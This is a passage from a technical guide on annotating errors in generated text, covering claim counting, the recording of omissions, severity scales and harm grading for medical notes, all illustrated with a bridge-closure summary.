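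Checking the larger units detected false statements at least as well as checking the smaller ones on three datasets, and needed 24–73% fewer calls to the checking model. But when Iqbal and colleagues compared two automatic ways of forming the units, the one that matched the human groupings better was worse at detecting false statements. The best size may also depend on the checking model. According to *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025), different models are most confident with claims of different sizes, though a model may not be most accurate at the size where it is most confident.

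Some splits are clearly too fine. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) told annotators not to split a date into one claim for the year and another for the day. Splitting "1 July" into a day and a month would give Summary A credit for getting the day right.

Annotators can disagree even when they have detailed instructions. Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025), in *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, gave people and language models guidelines for listing the facts in German administrative documents. They still differed over how finely to split conditions and phrases joined by "and". For example, "The dog was brown and very tall" could be one fact or two. The human evidence is thin because only three documents had two human annotators. The models were from 2024 or earlier.

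### Repeated and trivial claims

A text can score high on factual precision by stating obvious facts. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *CORE* that a biography of Joe Biden could score 100% by repeating that Biden is a human. Models they trained to write obvious or repetitive text easily exceeded 80% without conveying much knowledge.

Their remedy is to select a subset of the claims before checking them. Let $x_i$ be 1 if claim $i$ stays and 0 if it goes, and let $w_i$ be its weight. In simplified form, the program chooses the values that

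$$\text{maximize } \sum_i w_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_i + x_j \leq 1$$

for every pair of claims in which one implies the other. A further condition removes claims that the extractor has made up. The weight is higher for claims that one couldn't guess from the subject alone, so "Biden is a human" would count for almost nothing. One of their examples has four claims about the astronaut Michael Collins, from "was a pilot" to "was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission in 1969". Each implies the vaguer ones, so only one can stay, and the weights favor the most specific.

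Duplicates seem to matter much less when nobody is trying to raise the score. *DnDScore* (2024) applied the same filter to claims from several extraction methods. For most methods the scores changed by no more than two percent, and for one they fell by almost four percent.

Under the prompt in *DailyReport* (2026), a claim is removed as a duplicate if it states the same fact as another claim in different words, or if another claim fully contains its main fact. Two claims with different data or details both stay. "The piers have cracks" is therefore a duplicate of any claim that fully contains that fact.

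### Whether extraction is stable

Different extractors can return very different numbers of claims from the same material. In *Peerify* (2026), which tests the checking of claims in peer reviews, three extractors returned 739, 923 and 2,464 claims. *CREDENCE* (2026) reports that differences in prompts had caused gaps of up to 0.14 in a measure of extraction quality that runs from 0 to 1.

The same model with the same prompt can also give different results between runs. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a model twice listed the legal issues in 50 court judgments. The runs found 78 and 83 issues, and 63 of the 98 distinct issues (64%) appeared in both. Two human experts agreed with each other more than the two runs did. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), repeated extractions from two models' written reasoning had a higher overlap on the same measure, at 79% and 89%.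 Identifying a legal issue takes more interpretation than copying out a claim, which may explain the difference.

An extractor could list eight claims from a text in one run and ten in the next, and both lists could be accurate. In a manual check of 410 extracted claims, *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) found only one that misrepresented the text, plus three claims that the extractor had missed.

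Some extractors also cap the number of claims. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) limits the list to ten claims or four per sentence, whichever is smaller, so any answer of three or more sentences can have at most ten. Freitag and colleagues told annotators to keep the worst errors, but this prompt has no rule for choosing which claims to keep, so a false statement near the end of a long answer might never be checked.

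### Counting rules for an annotation guide

These rules would settle most of the cases above:

1. Count two faults separately if correcting one would leave the other.
2. Mark the fewest words that contain the error. State whether spans may overlap and, if not, which error takes precedence.
3. Mark every occurrence of a repeated error, link the marks, and deduct points once.
4. Link an error to any earlier one that caused it, and deduct points again only if the text adds a new mistake.
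5. When two passages conflict, mark the one that the source contradicts. If there is no source to settle it, record one error with two locations.
6. Record bad order, or any other fault of the whole text, once and without a span.
7. If there is a cap, keep the most severe errors and note when a text reaches it.
8. When counting claims, use the same extractor and prompt for every text, remove duplicates, and report the number of claims with the score.

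## Recording what a text leaves out

An omission, such as the bus exemption missing from Summary A, has no span in the text to annotate, so the scheme must provide another way to record it. Annotators can add a marker to the text, insert the missing words, mark the relevant passage in the source, use a list of key facts, or rank whole texts. The choice determines whether a developer can later see what was missing and where it belonged.

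### Marking the text or its source

The simplest way to record omissions is to give annotators a marker to highlight. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) adds "[missing]" to the end of each translated segment. An annotator who finds an omission highlights this word and grades the omission as minor or major, like any other error. Kocmi and colleagues chose this over marking the source because they wanted a method that would also work for translated audio and video. The instructions in *Pearmut* (2026), which presents a newer annotation tool, still use the marker.

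This takes little effort, but the record doesn't show which facts are missing. If Summary A also left out the cost, the annotator would highlight the same word. WMT's separate field for omissions has the same drawback. Such records can still be useful for scoring. In Kocmi and colleagues' data, the number of omissions in a segment correlated at −0.45 with the annotators' overall ratings, compared with −0.52 for major errors and −0.20 for minor ones.

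Liu and colleagues recorded what was missing, where it belonged and how serious the omission was. Their annotators, who could see the source and a human translation, typed the missing words into an editable copy of the machine translation and marked them as an omission with a severity level. But this requires annotators to write the missing words, and inserting them shifts all the text that follows. If an annotator adds "Buses are exempt." after Summary A's first sentence, the repeated sentence about the cracks moves from character 132 to character 150. A developer would have to convert the positions before comparing them with marks on the original text.

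Liu and colleagues also decided during the work to count missing punctuation as an omission. They recorded 1,914 omissions in 1,402 Cantonese sentences and 534 in 2,009 Mandarin sentences, so some of these may be missing punctuation rather than missing information.

Marking an omission in the source avoids the typing and the shifted positions. Under the guidelines in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026), annotators mark an omission only in the source and an addition only in the translation. For Summary A, they would highlight "Buses are exempt" in the newspaper item. This suits translation, where nearly everything in the source should reappear. A summary is supposed to drop much of its source, so the annotator also has to decide which omissions are errors and which are sensible cuts.

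Omissions are easier to record when the source is already divided into items, as structured data is. Annotators in *XQDT* (2026) copy out each data item that the generated text doesn't mention. If the text mentions an item but gives the wrong value, they record it as incorrect instead of missing.

### Checking key facts one by one

A list of key facts divides any source into items that an annotator can check. Song, Su and colleagues (2024), in *FineSurE*, define a key fact as a concise sentence with one piece of information, involving at most two or three people or things. A language model receives the list and the summary. For each key fact, it reports whether a reader could infer the fact from the summary and, if so, from which sentences. The score is

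$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{key facts that the summary conveys}}{\text{all key facts on the list}}$$

The newspaper item about the bridge has six key facts:

| Key fact | Summary A | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The council voted 7–2 on 4 March. | "On 4 March the council voted 7–2" | conveyed |
| The closure applies to lorries over 7.5 tonnes. | "all traffic" | misstated |
| The closure starts on 1 June. | "1 July" | misstated |
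| Buses are exempt. | nothing | missing |
| An inspection found cracks in two piers. | "An inspection had found cracks in two piers." | conveyed |
| Repairs will cost £1.2 million. | "Repairs will cost £1.2m." | conveyed |

Summary A conveys three of the six, so its completeness is 50%. An annotator who checked only whether it mentions each topic would count five and score it 83%. The stricter score is better for a reader who wants to know how much correct information the summary contains. Recording "misstated" and "missing" separately, as in the table, avoids counting the wrong date as both a factual error and an omission.

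*FineSurE* also uses the list to score conciseness, which it defines as the share of summary sentences that match at least one key fact. The sentence about the medieval market matches none, so it lowers the score. The repeated sentence about the cracks may not lower it, because it can match a key fact that the summary has already covered.

Song and colleagues tested the method on 2,500 news summaries for which people had already checked lists of key facts. With the human lists, GPT-4's completeness scores correlated at 0.688 with the human scores. The correlation was 0.571 when GPT-4 also wrote the lists, and 0.314 for G-Eval, a method in which the model rates the whole summary. The human lists had an advantage because the human scores came from the same lists. GPT-4's lists did almost as well as the human lists at ranking the 25 summarization systems, with a correlation of 0.905 against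 0.949.

Without a list, even recent models often fail to notice omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made flawed copies of medical consultation notes, removing a fact from some and adding or altering a fact in others. A language model scored the notes in eight ways, which varied the question, the form of the answer and the number of attempts. Counting ties as half, it gave the flawed copy the lower score in 79–94% of cases when a fact had been added or altered, but in only 50–63% when a fact had been removed. Guessing would give 50%.

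Fox and colleagues, from the AI evaluation company Composo, argue that the question "Is anything missing?" gives a model nothing to check, so they had models list the facts in the consultation transcript and then look for each one in the note. This flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete ones. The best method that scored whole notes flagged 8.3% and 6.5%, respectively. Listing the facts clearly helps, although it still misses about three-quarters of the notes with omissions. The comparison may exaggerate the benefit, because the model scored whole notes with its extended reasoning turned off.

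The list worked poorly when a fact was missing from its usual place but still appeared elsewhere in the note. For instance, an examination result might be missing from the examination section but appear in the diagnosis. A "present or absent" label cannot show that the fact is in the text but not where a reader would look for it. An annotator could handle such cases by listing where each key fact should appear.

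*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) describes an automatic test that changes the source instead of searching the summary. A program replaces one fact in the source with a plausible alternative and measures how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the same summary. Changing the vote in the newspaper item from 7–2 to 6–3 should make Summary A much less likely, because it gives the vote as 7–2. Changing the exemption from buses to taxis should make little difference, because Summary A mentions neither. A small drop suggests that the summary omits the fact, but someone still has to choose which facts to test.

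### Ranking texts by completeness

Annotators can also compare whole texts and choose the one that leaves out less. This requires no list, and the results can train a reward model for completeness, but they don't show what is missing. Kocmi and colleagues report that the yearly translation contests adopted rankings of whole translations in 2008 because they took less effort than separate ratings for meaning and fluency, and annotators agreed more.

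Comparing two texts can help an annotator notice an omission. Someone who reads Summary A beside a summary that mentions the buses will probably see that Summary A leaves them out, but if neither mentions them, the comparison won't reveal the omission. Texts that omit different things are also hard to rank. One summary might lack the bus exemption and another the repair cost, and the annotator's choice would depend on whether they were thinking of a bus passenger or a taxpayer.

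### What belonged in the text

Calling something an omission assumes that it belonged in the text. Annotators can decide what belongs by using a reference text, their own judgment, an agreed checklist or what earlier writers included.

A reference text, such as an expert's summary, is convenient because the annotator only has to compare two texts, but the reference may leave things out. Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinicians' notes against the transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In the larger of the two collections, 56% of all discrepancies were missing facts. A system that included those facts would get no credit for them if the notes were the reference. The check was strict, however, since a clinician can reasonably leave part of a conversation out of a note.

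Relying on the annotator's judgment takes no preparation, and an expert can consider what a particular reader needs. But annotators may have different readers in mind. Ramnath and colleagues therefore used two fixed rules for their conversation summaries. The milder rule required a summary to mention every turn except greetings, and 29.7% of the summaries broke it. The stricter rule required every detail, and 73.4% broke it. Ramnath and colleagues call the stricter rule unrealistic and leave intermediate standards to people who know how the summaries will be used.

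A checklist gives every annotator the same standard and lets them settle disagreements before they see any summaries. But someone has to write a checklist for each source, and annotators cannot record the omission of a fact that is not on it. If the list for the newspaper item lacked the bus exemption, Summary A would convey three of five key facts and omit none.

As with atomic claims, the size of the items affects the score. If the list separated the date of the vote from its result, Summary A would convey four of seven key facts, or 57% instead of 50%. *LongRecall* (2025) recommends dividing the checklist and the text being judged into pieces of similar size. Otherwise, one long item might correspond to several claims in the text, and a partial match would be hard to score.

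### Learning from earlier summaries

A model can learn from earlier summaries what their writers chose to include. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) uses this to find omissions in machine-written summaries of hospital stays, where several clinical studies have found omissions to be the most common error. It assesses separately whether a source sentence is salient, meaning that a clinician would include its content, and whether the new summary covers it.

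To learn salience, Lin and colleagues collected the records of 5,000 hospital admissions, along with the clinicians' summaries. GPT-5-mini compared each of the 2.9 million sentences in the records with the clinician's summary and labeled 5.9% as directly included, 30.5% as indirectly related and the rest as unrelated. The researchers then trained a smaller model to predict, from the record alone, which sentences fall into the first two groups.

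For a new admission, the trained model ranks the record's sentences by salience and keeps the top 100. A language model then checks each of these against the machine-written summary:

$$\text{candidate omissions} = \{\text{100 most salient sentences}\} \cap \{\text{sentences not covered}\}$$

The language model does not rate the importance of every sentence in the record, which makes the process 5.6–6.7 times cheaper than if it did. Checking one summary cost between $0.03 and $0.13.

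Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidate omissions for each of 25 summaries, without knowing which method had produced them. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.64 of OmitEHR's candidates per summary, compared with 3.32 for a method in which GPT-5-mini judged salience. When both clinicians had to agree, the averages were 2.84 and 0.68. Most rejected candidates were facts that a clinician considered unimportant, and fewer were already in the summary. This suggests that deciding what belongs in a summary is harder than checking whether it is there.

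These figures show how many of the suggestions were right, but not how many omissions the method missed. To measure that, clinicians would have to read about 580 sentences per admission. The review also contained no decoys, such as facts that the summaries already covered, so it is unclear how often the clinicians would have accepted a false suggestion.

The evidence that OmitEHR judges salience better than GPT-5-mini is weaker. OmitEHR was better at picking out salient sentences on a large test set, but GPT-5-mini had produced the labels for both training and testing. On 300 clinician-labeled sentences, the two did not differ significantly under the same definition of salience. OmitEHR did better on one of two measures when only directly included content counted as salient.

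A standard learned from earlier writers also reproduces their habits. If summaries of council news usually left out exemptions, a model trained on them would rank "Buses are exempt" low. The sentence might then never reach the coverage check, even though a bus passenger would want to know.

### Why omission and addition rates are hard to compare

An omission is missing from the source's side of the comparison, so annotators usually divide the number of omissions by the number of source sentences or key facts. They find added content in the output and divide it by the number of output sentences. Summary A has one error of each kind, but the rates differ:

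| Error in Summary A | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| bus exemption missing | 6 key facts | 17% |
| bus exemption missing | 3 sentences in the newspaper item | 33% |
| market sentence added | 5 sentences in Summary A | 20% |

Omissions can therefore look rarer or more common than additions, depending on the divisor. Output length also affects the comparison. If Summary A repeated its last sentence three more times, its addition rate would fall from 20% to 12.5%, while its omission rate would stay the same.

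*MockConf* (2025), a dataset of speeches that students interpreted into another language, has the same problem. Passages with omitted facts made up 13.3% of the original speeches, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words), and passages with added facts made up 4.0% of the interpreters' speech. Because the two percentages refer to different texts, we can't conclude from them that the students omitted facts about three times as often as they added them.

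Dividing both counts by the number of summaries gives them a common denominator, as does reporting the share of summaries with at least one error of each kind. But the comparison still depends on how an omission is defined. In DIAL-SUMMER, 70.3% of the summaries contained at least one hallucination, a category that covers most of its other error types. By comparison, 29.7% missed a turn and 73.4% missed at least one detail.

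Annotators who mark omissions in the source also record where the missing content was. Ramnath and colleagues found that most missed turns came from the middle of the conversation. They suggest this is because many conversations open with greetings, which did not count, and because the summaries focused too much on the ending. The finding comes from one summarization model, Llama 3.3 70B, and does not show that any given turn in the middle was more likely to be missed. A middle section with more turns would contribute more omissions even if every turn were equally likely to be missed. Even so, an annotator who is short of time should not check only the beginning and end of a source.

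### Open-ended answers

A question such as "What should I know about vitamin D?" has no single source that limits what the answer could include. The standard for judging omissions has to come from the question and the person asking it. If a haulier asks when Mill Lane bridge closes to heavy lorries, "1 June, for lorries over 7.5 tonnes" is a complete answer, although it gives only two of the six key facts in the newspaper item.

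One early approach set a target number of facts based on how many a group of models typically produced. *VeriFact* (2025) criticizes using the same number for every question. A short factual question needs fewer facts than a request for a biography, and an answer can reach the target with true facts that hardly matter. *VeriFact* instead provides verified reference facts for each question. For questions from Reddit, these facts come from several popular human answers, so the standard still depends on what other writers included.

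Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, build the list from web pages or other documents retrieved for the question. A language model extracts facts from them, and a program merges the duplicates. The model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question and its importance to the topic. These ratings determine the fact's weight $w_i$, and the score is

$$\text{weighted recall} = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

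where $c_i$ is 1 if the answer conveys fact $i$ and 0 if it does not. Applied to the newspaper item, a weight of 2 for the lorry limit and the start date and 1 for the other four facts would give Summary A a score of 3/8, or 37.5%. Its unweighted score is 50%, but it gets both of the heavier facts wrong.

The quality of the list depends on the documents used to build it. In tests on biographies, the retrieved evidence supported 6–14% of the claims in the models' answers. Most of the other claims were neither supported nor contradicted, which suggests that the evidence covered too little of each person's life to show what a complete biography should contain. The models tested were small or old, such as GPT-4o mini, but the documents would have the same gaps if newer models were tested.

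Jafari and colleagues conclude that models are much better at making supported claims than at covering the relevant facts. They compare the share of an answer's claims that are supported with the share of listed facts that the answer covers, so the difference depends partly on how the claims and the list were compiled. On one of their three datasets, three of the six models scored higher for coverage than for support. The coverage scores are more useful for comparing models that answer the same questions and are scored against the same list.

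## Grading how serious each error is

The annotator graded the error "1 July" in Summary A as major because it would mislead a haulier, but the same mistake would matter very little to a historian writing about the council. The missing bus exemption still has no severity level because its importance also depends on the reader. A severity scale therefore has to specify the reader and how they will use the text.

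### What severity can mean

The simplest measure of an error's severity is its distance from the truth, but errors of similar size can do different amounts of harm. Suppose a bridge closes on 1 June. If a text gives the date as 1 July, a haulier relying on it would find the bridge closed in June. An error of "1 May" is about as large but less harmful, because the haulier would only take a needless detour in May.

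Severity can also mean how much an error hinders understanding. *FEANEL* (2025), a benchmark of errors in schoolchildren's English, has five levels, from a slip such as "friand" for "friend" to a sentence that nobody can follow. By this measure "1 July" is hardly an error, because the sentence is clear.

For most factual texts, it is more useful to grade an error by its consequence for someone who acts on the text. Prieto Ramos (2023), in *Framework for Translation Quality Metrics*, applies this idea to legal translation with four levels: minor, significant, major and critical. Errors of the same type, incorrect data, can fall at different levels. A wrong year in the first of several mentions of a date is significant. An error that changes a deadline can be major. Turning $870,941 of interest into 870.94 million is critical, because someone might have to pay the larger amount.

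An error's consequences depend partly on whether the reader notices it. Nguyen and Zang (2026), in *Equal CER, Unequal Damage*, study software that reads printed text, and grade each wrong character by how hard it is to notice and repair. Anyone can repair "strategicallv", but a reader who sees "ACFD" instead of the agency name "AGFD" has no reason to suspect an error. "1 July" would be at the top of their scale for any reader. *ParseBench-2* (2026) uses similar reasoning for software that converts documents. It grades a wrong value in a form as critical, but a missing value as only major if its caption remains, because the reader can see the gap. The missing bus exemption leaves no visible gap, so the lower grade doesn't apply.

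*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) points out that a falsehood does different harm when a user discounts it than when a user acts on it, although both cases get the same label. Some scales don't measure the effect on the reader. *Tone Matters* (2026), which tests models that describe images, defines severity as how confident and specific the invented content is.

These meanings can put errors in opposite orders. In *Some Grammatical Errors are Frequent, Others are Important*, Choshen, Shifman and Abend (2022) asked American crowdworkers to rate how much the mistakes in a sentence bothered them, from 1 to 100, then estimated how much each error type contributed to the ratings. Spelling and similar errors were among the most bothersome, but *FEANEL* ranks them lowest. Choshen and colleagues expect the ratings to change with the setting, since people may judge a sentence harshly in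 an academic paper but not in an email. A scheme built for one use can therefore fail in another. SAE International's *J2450_201608 Translation Quality Metric* (2016), the standard for car service information, excludes owner's manuals and marketing from its scope because it does not measure errors of style.

### Judgment, lookup table or graded scale

Freitag and colleagues let their translators choose each error's severity, with only short definitions to guide them. They defined a major error as one that may confuse or mislead the reader because it significantly changes the meaning or appears in a prominent place. This lets annotators take context into account, but some are stricter than others. For Chinese-to-English, the six translators' average penalties ranged from 0.71 to 1.26 times the overall average, partly because they also found different numbers of errors.

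Huang and colleagues wanted to avoid this subjectivity, which is why PolyTope looks up the level in a table. Applied to Summary A, the table gives these results:

| Fault in Summary A | Type and sentence part | Level from the table | Level by judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "all traffic" | inaccuracy, object or attribute | critical or major | major |
| "1 July" | inaccuracy, number or time | critical | major |
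| "The piers have cracks." | duplication, whole sentence | major | minor |
| sentence about the market | addition (the nearest type), whole sentence | major | minor |
| missing bus exemption | omission, whole sentence | critical | depends on the reader |

The table assigns an error the same severity for a haulier as for a historian. Annotators still need some judgment, because the error is critical if they class "all traffic" as an object but major if they class it as an attribute. Their scores on 20 documents correlated at 0.86, which is good agreement, but using the same table would produce some of that agreement even if its severity levels were wrong.

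The third method is to grade on a longer scale and group the grades afterwards. In FACET, the system that Kim and colleagues entered in WMT's 2026 contest, a language model grades each translation error from 1, a slight change of wording, to 4, a substantial distortion. A program then converts grades 1 and 2 to minor, and 3 and 4 to major. Keeping the original grades lets developers move the boundary between minor and major without repeating the annotation. They can also treat the lowest grade separately, as Kim and colleagues did when they discarded grade 1 errors from their consistency check, where many were false alarms about ordinary word endings. However, the conversion puts errors graded 2 and 3 in different categories, though they may be nearly alike, and no longer distinguishes errors graded 3 from those graded 4.

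### How many levels

W3C's *MQM Terminology* describes severity levels from neutral to critical. Freitag and colleagues kept neutral, for matters of taste that should not affect the score, but dropped critical. They argued that an error is critical when it does disproportionate harm in a particular application, and their translations were not for any particular application. Annotators would therefore have had to guess whether an error was major or critical, whereas it is easier to tell a real error from an imperfection.

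Later evidence supports their worry about that boundary. Fox and colleagues had a clinician regrade 20 facts from medical consultations. A model had rated seven of them critical, and the clinician kept that rating for only three. WMT (2025) counted critical errors as major when it calculated scores.

But a scale with two levels can leave out the worst errors. For its error-detection task, WMT (2025) defined major errors as those that affect meaning or usability without making the text unusable. Read literally, this leaves no level for errors that make the text unusable. WMT's 2026 definition of major errors has no such limit.

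Keeping a "critical" level lets a scheme treat one error as decisive. Prieto Ramos allows a single critical error to disqualify a translation. *ParseBench-2* tests scoring programs by inserting errors of known severity into documents and checking that the critical ones lower the score enough. Both schemes are for uses where the designers could say what would count as serious harm. Another way to clarify the level is to list what belongs in it. WMT's *Critical error categories and examples* includes translations that introduce abuse, such as one that turns "a band of brothers" into "a band of bastards". Annotators can apply such a list fairly consistently, but it cannot include serious errors that nobody foresaw.

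Adding middle levels helps less than one might expect. In *HALAS* (2026), a language model graded invented content in speech transcripts as minor, moderate or severe, and moderate was the least common grade for every transcription system. Finer grades can still help to choose between two nearly correct texts. Nguyen and Zang had a model grade on five levels, then averaged the levels, weighting each by the probability the model assigned to it. Readers comparing pairs of transcriptions in three languages agreed with these averages more often than with a three-level version. The extra detail came from the model's probabilities, so this doesn't show that human annotators should use more levels.

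### Whether severity should follow the error type

If every factual error is major by rule, the severity level only repeats the error type. PolyTope comes close to this. In its table, 2,656 of the errors in the ten summarization systems are critical, 2,196 are major and only 94 are minor. BertSumExt, a system that builds summaries by copying sentences from the source, had 185 omissions and 184 critical errors, so the critical count added almost no information to the omission count.

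Free grading may produce a similar pattern. Freitag and colleagues told annotators to set severity independently of type, but in the English-to-German translations, 24.2% of accuracy errors were major, compared with 1.8% of fluency errors. For Chinese-to-English, the figures were 69.3% and 10.5%. These figures alone don't show whether the annotators graded by type out of habit or whether errors of meaning really are more serious than errors of grammar.

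An error's type doesn't determine its severity. Only 27.2% of mistranslations into German were major, against 71.5% of those into English, so grading every mistranslation as major would have contradicted the annotators in most of the German cases. Different people graded the two languages, so some of the difference may come from how strict they were. Even a type that is usually trivial, such as punctuation, can include serious errors. Freitag and colleagues give the example of "Let's eat, grandma", where losing the comma changes the meaning.

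Nguyen and Zang tested whether an error's severity depends on its context as well as its type. For each kind of character error, they calculated the average severity that a model had assigned across a large collection. Reading "y" as "v" averaged 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the model rated the error in "strategicallv" 0.25 when given the whole line, and human readers rated it 0.20. In English, Vietnamese and Chinese, the grades based on the whole line still tracked readers' ratings after the researchers controlled for the type averages. Character errors are much simpler than errors in a summary, but context probably matters at least as much for whole facts.

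A designer can check whether severity grades add information beyond the error type by counting how often annotators use each severity level within each type. If annotators call 97% of factual errors major, the designer should either stop asking them to grade the severity of factual errors or define the levels so that a wrong closure date and a wrong middle initial get different grades.

### Severe errors behind an error rate

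A percentage of wrong answers treats a slightly wrong date and an invented court case alike. Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, measured how much this hides. The study put 10,000 questions in eight subjects, such as law, history and finance, to 21 models with downloadable weights, among them Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V3.2. Two other language models graded each answer from 0 to 4 in half-point steps, with a further model to settle large disagreements. Some of the points on the scale are:

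| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | trivial imprecision that would not mislead a careful reader |
| 1.0 | a wrong detail in an essentially correct answer |
| 2.0 | a wrong claim that a typical reader would rely on |
| 3.0 | an answer built around a wrong central claim |
| 3.5 | invented information in one part of the answer |
| 4.0 | an answer that is largely invented and expresses no doubt |

Wang then borrowed a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes:

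$$\log_{10} N(M \ge m) = a - b\,m$$

Here $N(M \ge m)$ is the number of errors with a severity of at least $m$, $a$ sets the overall number, and $b$ is the rate at which errors become rarer as severity rises. If $b$ is 1, raising $m$ by one point cuts $N(M \ge m)$ to a tenth. A smaller $b$ means a larger share of the errors is severe.

Two models could have the same error rate and different values of $b$. Among 210 pairs, Wang reports 85 with error rates within five percentage points of each other but clearly different values of $b$. That count uses human grades, while using model grades gives 31 pairs. The lower count is safer because the human study that the paper describes covered only 519 answers from 15 models.

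The paper's own counts weaken its main example, a comparison of DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B. Both models made errors on about 59% of questions, and DeepSeek's lower $b$ (0.655, against 1.122 for Ministral) means its errors should be more dangerous. But both models had about 4,260 answers per million at grade 3 or above, and Ministral had more at grade 2.5 or above (18,291 per million, against 11,028 for DeepSeek).

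The likely reason is that Wang fitted the formula to a different part of the scale for each model. On the full set of questions, the fit for DeepSeek began at 0.5 and the fit for Ministral at 2.5. The formula assumes that errors become rarer at a constant rate, in which case the starting point would not matter, but another curve fitted better for 17 of the 21 models. Wang calls these distributions heavy-tailed, meaning that severe errors are more common than a constant rate would predict. The value of $b$ then depends on where the fit begins. In one analysis, larger models had lower values of $b$, but they had higher values when every fit began at 1.5. The ranking of models by $b$ also almost disappeared when the scale had five levels instead of nine, although a human rater in a pilot had reliably distinguished only six.

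Even if $b$ summarises severity poorly, severity grades add information to an error rate, as a count of severe errors shows. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-Next-80B had similar error rates, at 61% and 59%, but Llama had 9,750 answers per million at grade 3 or above and Qwen had 3,252. In all, 58 pairs of models with similar error rates differed significantly on this count.

The absolute numbers are too high because the grading models often rated errors as more serious than they were. An expert checked 340 answers that the models had graded 2.0 and found that 33.5% deserved 0 or 0.5. Some of these were correct answers with many qualifications, and others used a synonym or a rounded figure. In a separate check of 100 answers, the models flagged every answer that a human rater considered severe, but they flagged about five times as many answers as the human did.

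The scale also mixes type with severity. Wang reports that fabrications made up none of the mildest errors and 39% of the most severe, and concludes that severe errors differ in kind from mild ones. Some of that difference follows from the scale's definitions, which reserve 3.5 and 4.0 for invented information. FACET similarly always gives invented content the highest grade. If the model made up the medieval market, both schemes would probably grade that sentence as more severe than "1 July", although only the date error would harm the haulier.

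### Why an average hides a disaster

If a model makes 100 errors, all graded 1.0 on Wang's scale, its mean severity is 1.00. If one of those errors were instead a 4.0, such as an invented law, the mean would rise only to 1.03. If ten of the others were also 0.5 instead of 1.0, the mean would fall to 0.98, and the model that invented a law would score slightly better than the model whose errors were all 1.0.

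It is safer to report how many texts contain an error at or above each level. This requires a large sample. If one summary in 1,000 contains a critical error, a check of 100 summaries has a 90% chance of finding none:

$$0.999^{100} \approx 0.90$$

It would take about 3,000 summaries to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one severe error. Counting small errors is not a reliable way to estimate how many severe ones there are. When Wang used errors on easy questions to predict the number of severe errors on hard questions, the prediction was too low for 17 of the 21 models.

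### Writing a severity guide

An annotation guide should begin by stating who will read the text and what they will use it for, for example "a haulier planning deliveries for June". This determines how serious it is to omit the bus exemption, which is minor at most for the haulier but would be major for bus passengers. If a text has several kinds of reader, the designers can grade each error for the kind it would hurt most, or record a separate level for each kind.

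Annotators also need examples on both sides of each boundary, because a typical minor error and a typical major one are easy to tell apart anyway. *RadMatch* (2026) does this for radiology reports, where a synonym is no error but a vaguer term for a harmless finding is minor. For the haulier, the examples might be:

| Boundary | Just below | Just above |
|---|---|---|
| no error / minor | "£1.2m" for "£1.2 million" | "The piers have cracks." repeated |
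| minor / major | "three piers" for "two piers" | "1 July" for "1 June" |
| major / critical | "1 July" for "1 June" | "the council voted against closing the bridge" |

The last part is a rule for two kinds of doubt. First, an annotator may be unsure whether something is an error. Kim and colleagues tell their model to report only errors it is certain about, and to drop any whose explanation would need the word "might". This reduces false alarms but probably misses some real errors. Second, an annotator may be sure of the error but not of its level. Nguyen and Zang prompt their model again if it gives no clear grade, and assign the maximum if the second answer is also unclear. Choosing the higher level makes sense when a person will review the serious errors, since checking a false alarm takes only a few minutes. When the grades are used to rank systems, the rule can favor the higher or the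 lower level, as long as every annotator follows it. Marking the doubtful cases lets the designers check whether the ranking depends on them.

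## Grading errors in medical text by possible harm

A severity guide has to specify who will read the text and what they will use it for. In medicine both are clear, because a clinician reads the text and uses it to treat a patient. Medicine also has the most developed methods for grading generated text by the harm an error could do. Depending on the method, clinicians grade the sentences of a consultation note, the errors in a hospital summary, the actions an answer recommends or the findings in an X-ray report.

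### A consequence test for each sentence

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) classify an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management when left uncorrected, and as minor otherwise. They tested 18 ways of producing consultation notes, mostly different prompts for GPT-4, on 25 consultations each, for a total of 450 notes.

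Two doctors compared each note with the consultation transcript. They marked a note sentence as a hallucination if the transcript did not support it. They marked a transcript sentence as an omission if it was clinically relevant and the note left it out. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

| | Sentences checked | Errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 12,999 in the notes | 191 (1.47%) | 84 (44% of hallucinations) |
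| Omissions | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 (3.45%) | 286 (16.7% of omissions) |

Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to lead to harm. This holds per error, but the notes had more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. The omission count may be too high, because a symptom that takes up three sentences of conversation can count as three omissions.

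The severity labels helped the team choose between prompts. One new prompt produced slightly more hallucinations than the original, but most were minor, and major and minor omissions both fell. Another version extracted a list of facts from the transcript before writing the note. It produced 25 major hallucinations, compared with 4 for a prompt that wrote the note directly, and the team dropped it. Each version was tested on only 25 notes, so smaller differences, such as a fall from 4 major hallucinations to 1, could easily be due to chance.

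For the major errors, the team added a risk grade based on the rules for certifying medical devices. The grade combines an error's consequence with its likelihood. The consequence depends on both the injury and the number of patients, so one death falls in the second-highest class and several deaths fall in the highest. The likelihood ranges from "very low" (errors in under 1% of notes) to "very high" (errors in over 90%).

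This likelihood is the chance that the error appears in a note, not the chance that it hurts anyone. A dangerous error that every doctor would notice can therefore get the same risk grade as one that nobody would notice. A single batch of 25 notes also can't show that an error belongs in the lowest class, fewer than 1% of notes, because one error in 25 is already 4%.

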